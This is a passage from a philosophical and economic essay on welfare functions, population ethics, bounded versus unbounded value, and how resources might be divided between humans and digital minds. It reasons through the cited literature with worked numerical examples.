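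Greaves distinguishes this theoretical claim from the practical claim that the best outcome people can actually bring about is always one with lives barely worth living. The total view doesn't imply the practical claim when resources are fixed. With 100 units of resources and a zero point of 1, total welfare is highest at a population of about 37, where it is about 37 units. It would be about 23 units with 10 people and about 1 unit with 99.

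The level of consumption that maximizes total welfare would still be low by modern standards. If the neutral level is about $500 a year, as Jones and Klenow's figures suggest, the welfare-maximizing level is about $1,360, two-thirds of what the average Indian in their data consumed. According to Maskin, Dasgupta answers Parfit by saying that once we establish where zero lies, we should accept that any life above it is good. Maskin finds the logic unassailable, but adds that parents want their children's lives to be really good. Someone who thinks of future people as their children might therefore create them only if their lives would meet some higher standard.

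Greaves calls the fixed stock of resources unrealistic, because people produce most of what they consume. Counting that production can bring the practical claim back. In one example from the comments on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, N people have N + √N units of resources, so each new person adds slightly more than they need to reach zero welfare. The best population is then as large as possible, with everyone just above zero. Another commenter noted that people also produce friendship, which might make life worth living on bare rations. But more people can't increase the amount of starlight, so a fixed R describes starlight much better than it describes farms and factories.

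### Longer lives

A person who can buy extra years faces the same calculation. Suppose someone has a store of energy E and spreads it over T years. If the value of a life is the sum of its years, the total is

T · ln(E / (T·c0))

This has the same form as the formula for N people sharing R. The best plan is to consume e (about 2.7) times the zero point c0 each year for E/(e·c0) years, so lifetime welfare is proportional to E. If future wealth can buy longer life instead of more entertainment, as Bostrom suggests it might, a single person's welfare could therefore be linear in wealth.

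However, time would run out long before energy did. If eight billion people stored one year of the smaller endowment, each could live on 272 watts for 370 trillion years, about 27,000 times the present age of the universe. Suppose instead that they could store ten billion years of it, roughly the Sun's lifetime, but that nobody could live longer than 100 trillion years. Everyone would then spread their energy over the maximum lifespan, and welfare would again grow logarithmically with energy. A 0.01% share would be worth 64% of the whole, somewhat less than the 73% without longer lives but far more than 0.01%.

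The sum of years may also be the wrong measure. Another commenter on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* imagined that each life starts with an infancy that uses resources but has no value. If all later years are equally good, a few very long lives are best, because fewer resources go to infancy. If a person's later years add less and less, perhaps because they have already done what they most wanted to do, then past some age the resources would do more good in a new life. For example, if lifetime welfare grew with the square root of the years after infancy, total welfare would be greatest when those years were exactly as long as infancy. Few people would accept that as a reason to end a life, which is a problem for the total view because it gives no weight to a person's claim to go on living.

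### Copies

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a copy of a digital mind is complete at once, so an operator could delete a mind and replace it with a newer edition. They expect that current software habits, applied to digital minds, could lead to huge numbers of short lives. If only moments of experience count, the deaths do not reduce welfare. If each death is itself a loss of d units of welfare and lives last T years, deaths reduce each mind's welfare by d/T a year. With d = 1, this is 0.01 for a century-long life but 365 for a life of one day, far more than any power supply could offset.

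Whether a copy is the same individual matters most to the mind being copied. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the original. If it is a second instance, copying gives the original more life, as running faster would, and its welfare can be linear. If it is a new person, the original gains nothing directly, because it can't feel the copy's pleasures, and its own welfare stays logarithmic.

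Another objection is that two copies with exactly the same experiences may not have twice the welfare of one, because a single experience running on two machines might count only once. Identical copies would then add nothing, but making the copies differ would be easy. With 152 bits of variation in their experiences, all 4 × 10^45 digital minds that the larger endowment could power at 20 watts each could be different. The objection matters only if minds must differ a great deal to count separately.

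Counting individuals is harder still because AI systems can be cloned or forked. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) notes that one model on one cluster of chips might also play a hundred different virtual friends. He counts each friend separately because he wants to know how many apparent individuals people will deal with. He also considers counting basic computations or measuring welfare directly.

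For a given amount of power, total welfare depends only on welfare per watt. If the hundred friends are one mind, total welfare may be a hundred times smaller than a headcount suggests, but doubling the power still doubles it. Dasgupta argued in *Population, consumption and resources* (1997) that both average and total theories of optimum population rely on a defective concept of personhood, and copying strengthens that objection.

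### What lowers the slope and what breaks the line

A critical level is a welfare level, above zero, that a new life must exceed to make the world better. If the critical level is k, each life counts for ln(c/c0) − k, and the resources per life that maximize total value rise to e^(1+k) times c0. Total value is still proportional to R, so a 0.01% share is still worth 0.01% of the whole, but the total is lower by a factor of e^k. With k = 1, value per watt falls to 37% of what it was. If k is the welfare of the average American, about 4.2, it falls roughly 70-fold. The drawback of a critical level is that adding people with good lives below it makes the world worse.

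Fixed resource needs have a similar effect. If every life needs an extra 10·c0 that does nothing for its welfare, total welfare is highest when each life gets 8.6 times c0 on top of that, and welfare per watt falls by about two-thirds. Lives with larger fixed needs should therefore also get more resources beyond those needs, but total welfare remains proportional to R.

Under the average view, welfare is not linear in resources. Greaves shows that, with fixed resources, this view favours a population of one. That person would have 57 units of welfare from the smaller endowment and 48 from a 0.01% share of it, or 84% as much. Maskin mentions that the average view can imply that the best population is zero, which he calls absurd. In *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, Renström and Spataro find that, in a growing economy, the total view favours the fastest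 possible population growth and the average view favours the slowest. They propose a critical level to avoid both extremes.

On person-affecting views, adding people isn't an improvement in itself, so the population that counts is fixed and the logarithm applies. This matches a common intuition that creating people is morally neutral. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) examines how hard it is to turn that intuition into a coherent theory. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and most people would reject it for that.

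Even if new people count for less than existing people, almost any weight on them makes total welfare roughly linear again, because the endowment is so large. Going from 0.01% of the smaller endowment to all of it gives eight billion existing people a total of 7.4 × 10^10 units of welfare, and allows 2.9 × 10^24 units in new lives. The existing people's gain is larger only if a new person counts less than one 40-trillionth as much as an existing person. With the larger endowment, the weight would have to be another 10^20 times smaller.

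Shulman and Bostrom see the same problem for people who are unsure which view is right. If these people weight each view by its probability and add up the results, the total view wins even when they think it unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside some resources for existing humans regardless of that sum.

They also describe asymmetric views, on which we have strong reason to prevent bad lives but little or none to create good ones. In some versions, good lives are worth creating only to offset bad ones. Value would then rise with resources until the good lives balanced the bad, and then saturate.

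Matter could run short even if energy didn't. The bodies of 2.9 × 10^24 people would weigh about 35 times as much as the Earth. If each person also needed 1,000 times their own weight in air, soil and buildings, the total would far exceed the mass of all the planets in the Solar System. Once matter limits the number of people, extra power can only make existing lives richer, and total welfare grows logarithmically again.

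### Population and welfare since 1500

Economists have begun to apply the same formula to history. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, measured the growth of total welfare in 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, assuming logarithmic welfare from consumption. They express it as the growth in consumption per person that would be equally good if the population had stayed the same:

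welfare growth = v(c) · population growth + growth in consumption per person

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It equals ln(c/c0) when welfare is logarithmic, and when resources are fixed it equals 1 at the best standard of living. For the United States in 2006, v(c) is estimated at 4.87, based on a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million.

| 1960–2019, averages per year | Consumption per person | Population | v(c) | Total welfare | Share due to population |
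|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% | 79% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% | 66% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% | 34% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% | 34% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% | 22% |
| Average of 101 countries | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.7 | 6.2% | 66% |

Population growth accounts for two-thirds of the average country's welfare growth, or 51% when larger countries are given more weight. Since 1500, world consumption per person has risen about 20-fold and total welfare about 3,700-fold by this measure. The numbers look dramatic because the measure expresses the value of extra people as extra consumption, and it takes a great deal of consumption to match that value. The average growth of 6.2% a year is only about 2.6% when measured as the plain sum of welfare.

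The numbers depend on the welfare function. Weighting countries by population, Adhami and colleagues find average growth of 5.9% a year with the logarithm. The figure rises to 15.8% if η is two-thirds and falls to 4.4% if an American life is worth half as much. Consumption per person grew by 2.8% a year, so population adds at least 1.6 percentage points in every version they report. The logarithm may also fit history badly. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses changes in the value Americans place on their lives to estimate that lifetime welfare may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The usual functions imply only about a doubling, but the fivefold estimate depends heavily on the assumed interest rate.

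Longer lives add to population growth, and Adhami and colleagues value an added year of life the same whether it comes from a birth or a later death. They acknowledge that an extra year late in life could be worth more than an average year, because people have built up experiences and relationships, or less, because their health is poorer. To separate out the effect of longer lives, their *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare* (2025) recalculates population growth in 24 mostly rich countries with death rates held at early levels, 1960 in most cases. With those rates, population would have grown 0.53% a year instead of the actual 0.72%, so falling death rates produced about a quarter of the growth overall and most of it in Japan.

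With v(c) well above 1, 1% more people would be worth more on the total view than 1% more consumption for each existing person. These figures don't show that the world should have more people, because Adhami and colleagues don't address how population affects production, pollution or new ideas. They decline to give policy advice for that reason.

### How many people humans want

Policy C gives humans 0.01% of the endowment, and its value depends on how many people they want that share to support. The table assumes that the total view applies to humans only, up to some desired population. Beyond that population, extra resources make existing lives richer.

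| Largest human population wanted | Value of a 0.01% share, R = 10^15 | Value of a 0.01% share, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 73% | 89% |
| 10^15 | 60% | 87% |
| 10^20 | 18% | 84% |
| 10^24 | 0.01% | 81% |
| No limit | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A small share can be worth a lot even to someone who wants many descendants. A quadrillion people, over 100,000 times as many as are alive today, could live very well on 0.01% of the Sun's output, with 60% of the welfare they would get from all of it. The share becomes nearly worthless only when the desired population is too large for it to support.

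A consistent total utilitarian has no reason to insist that the extra lives be human, and so loses almost nothing under policy C. The policy is bad for someone who wants as many people as possible and wants them to be human. For them, a 0.01% share of the endowment has only 0.01% of the value of the whole, and a 10% share would be 1,000 times better. With a fixed population of eight billion, the same increase in share would raise the value only from 73% to 93% of the value of the whole.

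## Whether the value of a whole future is bounded

If the number of lives can grow, total welfare is proportional to resources, but a future with twice the total welfare needn't be twice as good. Once there are enough happy lives, each extra one may add less and less to the value of the future, so that this value approaches a ceiling. A ten-thousandth of the reachable stars could then be enough for a future of nearly the greatest possible value, and an impartial outsider would hardly care who got the rest.

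### Kinds of value function

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how much of the possible value a merely very good future would achieve. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles, so a future worth 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. Their test case is "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with minimal suffering. In what follows, it occupies a single star system.

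| Value function | Value of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| Unbounded and proportional to resources | Close to 0 |
| Bounded, counting everything in the universe | Close to 0 in practice |
| Bounded, counting only the difference humanity makes, with goods and bads summed separately | Can exceed 0.5, but a much larger future with a few bads can be worth less |
| The same, with goods and bads summed jointly | Can exceed 0.5 |

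Moorhouse and MacAskill call a value function "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best one and "fussy" if few do. They conclude that only the last row is easygoing. The first row is fussy because the Milky Way is one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled it would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also expect the best uses of a given amount of resources to be far better than nearly all other uses, so a civilisation could fill every reachable galaxy and still miss most of the value. However, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing a future as a hundred-thousandth as good as the best one makes it sound hollow, when it could be wonderful for everyone in it.

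The table doesn't include the logarithm, which is unbounded but grows more slowly than resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside value functions of this kind as less plausible, and fussier, than bounded ones. Applied to a whole future's total, the logarithm is almost linear in a large universe, and it shares some of the problems of unbounded value.

### Why a large universe straightens the curve

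Suppose the value of the universe is the logarithm of the total welfare in it. Let A be the part of the total that exists whatever we do, including past lives and any alien civilisations, and let x be the part we add. Then

ln(A + x) = ln A + ln(1 + x/A)

When x is small next to A, ln(1 + x/A) is almost exactly x/A, so

ln(A + x) ≈ ln A + x/A

The term ln A is the same in all our options, so it cancels when we compare them. Dividing x by A shrinks every gain by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of options, including gambles. We should therefore choose as if value were x. The same reasoning applies to many other curved functions, including bounded ones, because a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

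How short the stretch must be depends on how A compares with what the whole endowment could add. The table shows what fraction of the endowment's added value a 0.01% share provides, assuming that welfare is proportional to resources and that value is the logarithm of the universe's total welfare.

| What exists anyway, relative to what the whole endowment could add | Value of a 0.01% share |
|---|---|
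| 10^-15 | 73% |
| 1/10,000 | 7.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.2% |
| The same amount | 0.014% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.010% |

The bottom rows are probably closer to reality. According to the leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which could be infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a universe very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations.

Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for several views that don't simply add up welfare. On the average view, suppose there are Z background lives, with average welfare a, that will exist whatever we choose. Adding n people with welfare w raises the average by n(w − a)/(Z + n), which is close to n(w − a)/Z when Z is large. Each new person then counts for w − a, as if a were a critical level that a new life must exceed. Suppose we can either give ten billion people one more unit of welfare each or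 create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Without background lives, the average view always favours the first option. If there are enough background lives and their average welfare is zero, it favours the second once there are more than about 6.7 billion new people, just as the total view does. If the background average is 1, the threshold is 20 billion.

Animals on Earth can count as part of the background, as well as aliens. At any time in its recent history, the Earth has been home to quintillions of insects and other animals. But that is a small background next to the 10^44 digital lives per century that Newberry estimated for the affectable universe, so for a future on that scale, the argument works only if the background includes other civilisations.

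It also requires near-certainty that they exist. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the background is 1,000 times what the endowment could add, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is only 10^-15 times that amount. Using the endowment adds 34.5 units of value in the nearly empty universe and 0.001 in the crowded one, so the unlikely case accounts for almost all of the expected value. A 0.01% share is then worth 73% of the whole endowment, about the same as if the nearly empty universe were certain.

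The large-world argument also depends on the shape of the curve. It fails if value is 1 − e^(−T/B), where T is the universe's total and B is a fixed scale. A background total of A then multiplies all our gains by the same factor, e^(−A/B), so the function stays just as curved over our part of the universe however large A is. If B is small compared with what we could add, a small share still achieves most of the value we could add. The drawback of this function is that value falls exponentially as T drops below zero, so a universe with a large surplus of suffering would be almost unimaginably bad.

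### A bound on the difference we make

We can keep a bound that matters in a large universe by applying it only to what humanity adds and ignoring the background. But it is not obvious why the limits of our influence should affect how good things are. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer one prospect to another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some level.

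Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to contain nothing of value or 10 units of welfare. We can safely add 10 units, or choose a risky project that adds 21 units if the galaxy is empty and nothing if it isn't.

| | Total if the galaxy is empty | Total if it contains 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 10 | 20 |
| Risky project | 21 | 10 |

Suppose the universe would otherwise have either 0 or 10 units, with equal probability. The safe option adds 10 units either way, so the total is equally likely to be 10 or 20. The risky project adds 21 units if there would have been 0 and nothing if there would have been 10, so the total is equally likely to be 21 or 10. The risky project is therefore at least as likely to reach any given total. But if the value of adding d units is d/(d + 10), which can never exceed 1, the safe option is worth 0.5 and the risky project only half of 0.68, or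 0.34. Someone with this value function would choose the worse prospect for the universe because it makes their own contribution more reliable.

### Adding up goods and bads

A bound on our contribution also requires a rule for counting suffering. One rule subtracts all the bads from all the goods and applies the bounded function to the result. The other applies the function to the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts.

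Suppose u units of good have value u/(u + 1), so that one unit is worth half the upper bound, and u units of bad have an equal negative value. Humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 of good and none of bad. If we sum goods and bads jointly, subtracting the units of bad from the units of good before applying the function, the first option is worth 0.90 and the second 0.83. If we value them separately and then add the results, the first is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, and the second is still worth 0.83.

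If one unit is a star system's worth of common-sense utopia, a civilisation that fills all 2 × 10^21 reachable stars has goods worth almost exactly 1. If one star system's worth of its resources goes to something as bad as the utopia is good, separate summing subtracts 0.5, half the future's value. With 20 systems' worth, or one part in 10^20 of its resources, the future is worth 0.05. The enormous quantity of good can't compensate because its value is already near its ceiling, while the first few units of bad count nearly in full.

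We could reduce this problem by setting a low limit on how much bads can count in total, but that seems worse. If a world were already near that limit, separate summing would imply that we should add an arbitrarily large amount of suffering in exchange for a little extra happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore find the version with no meaningful lower bound the least implausible of the bounded views, although it makes even smaller amounts of suffering decisive.

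Joint summing tolerates some suffering, but it is oddly sensitive when goods and bads nearly balance. A million galaxies of bliss and a million galaxies of equally intense misery cancel out, so that future has the same value as extinction. Adding a happy civilisation around a single star would raise that future's value to 0.5. Without a lower bound, joint summing can also favour extinction. If the worst feasible future were 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would cancel out an otherwise certain best future.

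### The trouble with unbounded value

The reason to accept these difficulties with bounded value is that unbounded value favors gambles that almost nobody would take. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to resources and the near-best future fills 2 × 10^21 star systems, the gamble is worth about 2 × 10^16 utopias, so we should take it despite the near certainty of extinction.

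Without a limit on the prizes, there are gambles with infinite expected value. One is the coin-tossing game that Bernoulli tried to explain, known as the St Petersburg game. His logarithm solves the version in which the prize doubles with every toss. If the prize after n tosses is 2^n times the zero point, expected welfare is about 1.39 units, as good as a guaranteed four times the zero point. But the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the prize after n tosses is e^(2^n) times the zero point:

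| Tosses | Probability | Prize, as a multiple of the zero point | Welfare | Probability times welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7.9 × 10^13 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 64 | 1 |

Each row adds one unit to expected welfare and the rows never end, so the total is infinite. Any unbounded welfare function has the same problem, because we can choose prizes that double its value with every toss.

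An infinite expected value leads to strange choices. Every prize in this game is finite, so it is worth less than a fresh ticket. Someone who holds a ticket should therefore agree in advance to give up the prize, whatever it turns out to be, and pay a fee for a fresh ticket, even though the new ticket offers exactly the same chances as the old one.

Nobody could supply these prizes. If the largest possible prize were the output of all reachable stars, 10^35 times the zero point, the game would be worth about 7.3 units, the same as a guaranteed prize of 1,400 times the zero point. With logarithmic welfare, the game's expected value is therefore finite for anyone certain that the endowment is finite, but it becomes infinite again for anyone who gives even a tiny probability to unlimited prizes.

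### Timid or reckless

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem goes beyond expected values. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

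There are three ways to avoid this, and each has a drawback. A timid theory permits us to refuse one of the trades, however large the improvement in the prize. A reckless theory requires us to accept them all. A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas set the third aside. If we rank prospects by expected value, a theory is timid exactly when value has an upper limit, and reckless otherwise.

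Timidity has surprising consequences even for modest stakes. A theory that is timid about saving lives might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however vast. Suppose we change the 10% chance in steps. After the first step, the rescue saves 10,000 people in 99% of the cases where it would have worked and 999 in the other 1%. Each further step multiplies the first number by ten and lowers the second by one. After 1,000 steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and otherwise nobody is saved. If each step is an improvement, this final gamble is better than the original 10% chance, which contradicts the theory.

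Timidity can also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. Suppose we can create some number of good lives with a tiny probability, or a trillion times as many with a probability a trillion times higher. The second option seems obviously better. But if lives might exist in another galaxy in exactly the cases where the second option succeeds, a timid theory can imply that it isn't better, because the total value in those cases is already close to its upper bound.

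Recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles, as the St Petersburg tickets suggest. It also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas show that these problems arise for reckless theories in general, including those that don't rank prospects by expected value.

If we try to avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities, our conclusions depend on how we describe the outcomes. Ten more happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so we might have to ignore a 50% chance of getting them. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to give almost no weight to the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but they find that this leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

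Others think the paradox shows the limits of formal decision theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by the paradox, argues that we can sometimes set the theory aside without being irrational, as people did for almost all of history. That may be enough for someone who only has to refuse the devil's offer, but it helps little in deciding how to divide a galaxy. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against gambling a sure good on a tiny chance of a vastly greater one are untenable in full generality.

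### Where a ceiling would lie

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), several participants took positions on whether the value of a future has an upper bound. MacAskill described a happy society that lasts about five billion years but never leaves the solar system. If value is proportional to resources, this society achieves less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value, which he called the most problematic issue for classical utilitarianism. He also thought it problematic to prefer a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, to a guarantee of the original society.

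Mogensen pointed out that value could level off at a very high level, so that futures many orders of magnitude better than the present would still be possible. MacAskill accepted this in principle, but he thought a ceiling would probably be very low on a cosmic scale, because people believe in one on the basis of common-sense intuitions, and by those intuitions the solar-system society is already more than halfway there. Mogensen then gave another reason for a ceiling, which doesn't depend on intuitions about utopia. The axioms of expected utility theory, in their most natural extension to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require utility to be bounded. MacAskill agreed, but the height of the ceiling doesn't follow from this argument.

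If the value of a future is bounded, the value of a small share depends on how many star systems it takes to get close to the bound. Suppose value is u/(u + h), where u is the number of star systems put to good use and h is the number needed to reach half the maximum value. A 0.01% share of the reachable stars is 2 × 10^17 systems.

| Systems needed to reach half the ceiling (h) | Value of a 0.01% share, as a fraction of the value of all reachable stars |
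|---|---|
| 1 | Almost exactly 100% |
| 10^17 | 67% |
| 10^19 | 2% |
| 10^21 | 0.03% |

Michael St Jules, another participant, worried that value functions that give each additional individual less weight lead to egoism, or to favouring those whose moral status is most certain. MacAskill admitted that views with diminishing value are also "really problematic" and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

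### What these views leave for humans

If value is proportional to resources, or if a large universe makes it nearly so, reserving 0.01% of the endowment for humans reduces the possible value by at most 0.01%. How well the digital minds use their 99.99% matters far more. But neither view gives an impartial outsider a reason to reserve the share, because additional digital minds would produce more welfare from it than humans would.

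With a low ceiling and joint summing, either the human share or the digital minds' share would be enough to achieve nearly all the possible value. The outsider would therefore be content with any division that let either side flourish, including one that left humans nothing. With separate summing, the size of the human share also hardly matters, but what humans do with it matters a great deal, because a single star system's worth of suffering among their 2 × 10^17 systems would halve the value of the entire future.

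Some newer views give humans a positive claim. One is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), in which the value of an experience depends partly on how many very similar experiences exist. The first instances of a type count almost in full, but near-duplicates add less and less, up to a limit. Because the variety of possible experiences is finite, total value is bounded too. Under most population theories, an impartial planner with fixed resources would do best to fill the universe with copies of the single most efficient mind, and the view is partly a response to that prospect.

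On this view, a universe full of such copies would leave out the kinds of experience that make up human lives, and a small share could supply many of those experiences. But digital minds could have the same kinds of experience, so this is a reason to preserve human experiences rather than humans themselves. The essay also concedes that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept. For example, once a world contained enough suffering of one kind, more of it would make that world hardly any worse.

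A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why the view needs an upper bound instead of a logarithm, which also has diminishing returns. One answer, Menger's, is that a logarithm for each type of experience would leave total value unbounded, so the St Petersburg problem would return.

Group prioritarianism protects humans as a group. It adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function that flattens as it rises, and then sums the results for the groups. Suppose we replace one happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. The total view, the average view and ordinary prioritarianism all count this as an improvement, and we could repeat it until no humans were left. Super-beneficiaries like these raise the same problem as Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which turns resources into welfare so efficiently that maximising total welfare means giving it everything.

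With a square root as that function, and digital minds k times as efficient as humans, the best share for humans is

s = 1 / (1 + k)

This gives 0.1% if k is 1,000, and 0.01%, the share in policy C, if k is 9,999. The match depends on both the value of k and the use of a square root. Nobody knows how efficient digital minds will be, and a logarithm would give each group half for any k.

The view needs a principled way to draw the groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a separate group, and it ranks outcomes by total welfare if everyone belongs to one group. Splitting a group also seems to increase value even when no one's welfare changes, because √500 + √500 is about 45 while √1,000 is about 32. The view can avoid this by treating worlds with different groups as incomparable, but then it gives no reason to create digital minds and no reason to say that a world with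 only humans is better.

A large universe affects this view differently from how it affects the logarithm of total welfare. Suppose similar digital minds elsewhere already have 1,000 times as much welfare as the endowment could give digital minds here, and humans exist only on Earth. Extra welfare for digital minds then counts for much less. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share rises from 0.01% to about 10%.

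## Comparing units of welfare between humans and digital minds

To say that a digital mind is 10,000 times as efficient as a human at turning power into welfare, we need a unit of welfare that applies to both. Writing down a welfare function for each does not establish that their units match, so we cannot add up the results without a separate reason to think they do.

### Why the weights are free

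A person's choices alone don't determine the units of their utility function. If Alice would be equally happy with a cup of tea or a gamble with a 30% chance of coffee and a 70% chance of water, we could score water, tea and coffee as 0, 0.3 and 1, or as 0, 300 and 1,000, and predict the same choices. Even if we learn from Bob's choices that his utility from beer is 60% of the way from water to wine, we still can't tell whether he cares more about his drinks than Alice does about hers.

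In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi derived a way to add up welfare without first settling how to compare its units between individuals. If each individual maximises expected utility, a planner acting for all of them does too, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The result is strong because none of these conditions assumes that utilities should be added. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, the theorem leaves the weights undetermined. If we multiply one individual's utilities by 1,000 and divide their weight by 1,000, the planner's ranking stays the same.

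Let w be the weight on one unit of human welfare when one unit of digital welfare has a weight of 1. Besides converting the units, w can reflect a view about moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that the same interest counts for more in a being with higher status. On that view, w would be lower if digital minds had a higher status than humans. w can also reflect partiality, since a human planner might care more about humans.

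### What the weight decides

Suppose the planner divides R watts between N humans and as many digital minds as are worth running. Each human gets h watts and has a welfare of ln(h/100), because the human zero point is 100 watts. Digital minds also have logarithmic welfare, with a zero point of 1 watt, which is an illustrative figure. Since the planner can create more of them, their total welfare is greatest when each runs on about 2.72 times its zero point and has one unit of welfare. Every 2.72 watts therefore buys one unit, and the planner maximises

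w · N · ln(h/100) + (R − N·h) / 2.72

One more watt for a human adds w/h to this sum, and one more watt for digital minds adds 1/2.72. The best h makes the two equal:

h = 2.72 · w

If w is 1, each human gets 2.72 watts, about a fortieth of what it takes to stay alive.

The planner also has to decide whether to support humans at all. A human with 2.72·w watts adds w·ln(2.72·w/100) to the sum, but the same power would produce w units of digital welfare. The difference is

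w · ln(2.72·w/100) − w = w · ln(w/100)

which is positive only if w is above 100. That threshold is the ratio of the two zero points. At 272 watts, a human has one unit of welfare, and the same power would give one unit each to 100 digital minds.

| Weight on human welfare (w) | Power per human at the best h | Welfare of each human | Is a human worth supporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 W | −3.6 | No |
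| 50 | 136 W | 0.3 | No |
| 100 | 272 W | 1 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2,700 W | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 MW | 10.2 | Yes |

In the second row, humans could have lives worth living and the planner would still prefer to use their power for digital minds.

The derivation assumes that new digital lives count in full, that the number of humans is fixed, and that death counts the same as a neutral life. If a human death instead counts as −10 units, the threshold falls considerably. Keeping someone alive on 100 watts then adds 10w to the sum and forgoes 37 units of digital welfare, so it is worthwhile once w exceeds 3.7. The planner would keep humans at bare subsistence until w reached 37. If the planner can also create humans, the entire endowment goes to humans when w is above 100 and to digital minds when it is below.

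The best h doesn't depend on R, so with a fixed number of humans, any finite weight w gives them a fixed amount of power rather than a fixed share. Policy C, which gives humans 0.01%, would be the planner's best choice only if w were about 3.7 trillion for the smaller endowment, or about 4 × 10^32 for the larger one. Supporters of policy C are unlikely to have such weights in mind, so the case for it has to rest on compromise rather than a weighted sum.

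A government could face the same problem without trying to maximise anything. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income paid to both humans and digital minds. If the digital population grows quickly, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead pays whoever benefits most, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

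### Giving each side an equal say

One way to choose the weights is to require that no one's preferences have more influence than anyone else's. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare methods that put utility functions on a common scale by making some statistic equal across them. They mostly discuss a person uncertain between moral theories, but they regard comparing theories and comparing people as formally the same problem.

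The oldest of these methods equalises the range, so that everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and best outcome scores 1. It is simple and treats everyone symmetrically, but other rules share these features. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that we could instead set each person's worst outcome at 0 and make their scores add up to 1. Equalising the range also gives too much influence to anyone who sorts nearly all outcomes into two classes. If a digital mind only wanted a red button pressed, pressing it would count as much as the difference between the best and worst possible lives for a human.

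Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely scores are spread around their average. This method scales down a preference that splits outcomes into two classes, because its scores have a large spread for their range. But calculating a variance requires a probability for each outcome, and changing those probabilities changes the result.

We can treat humanity and the digital population as two parties. Humanity's value is the logarithm of its share, and the digital party's value is proportional to its share. We scale the two functions so that the difference in value between humans having bare subsistence and humans having everything is the same size for both parties, then find the division with the highest total value.

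| What is made equal | Human share, R = 10^15 | Human share, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Variance, if every share is equally likely | 29% | 29% |
| Variance, if every order of magnitude is equally likely | 1.2% | 0.33% |

All of these are far more than 0.01%. They also depend on counting the digital population as one party. If each of the 4 × 10^25 minds that the smaller endowment could run had the same say and the same logarithmic welfare as a human, everyone would get 20 watts, which is too little to keep a human alive.

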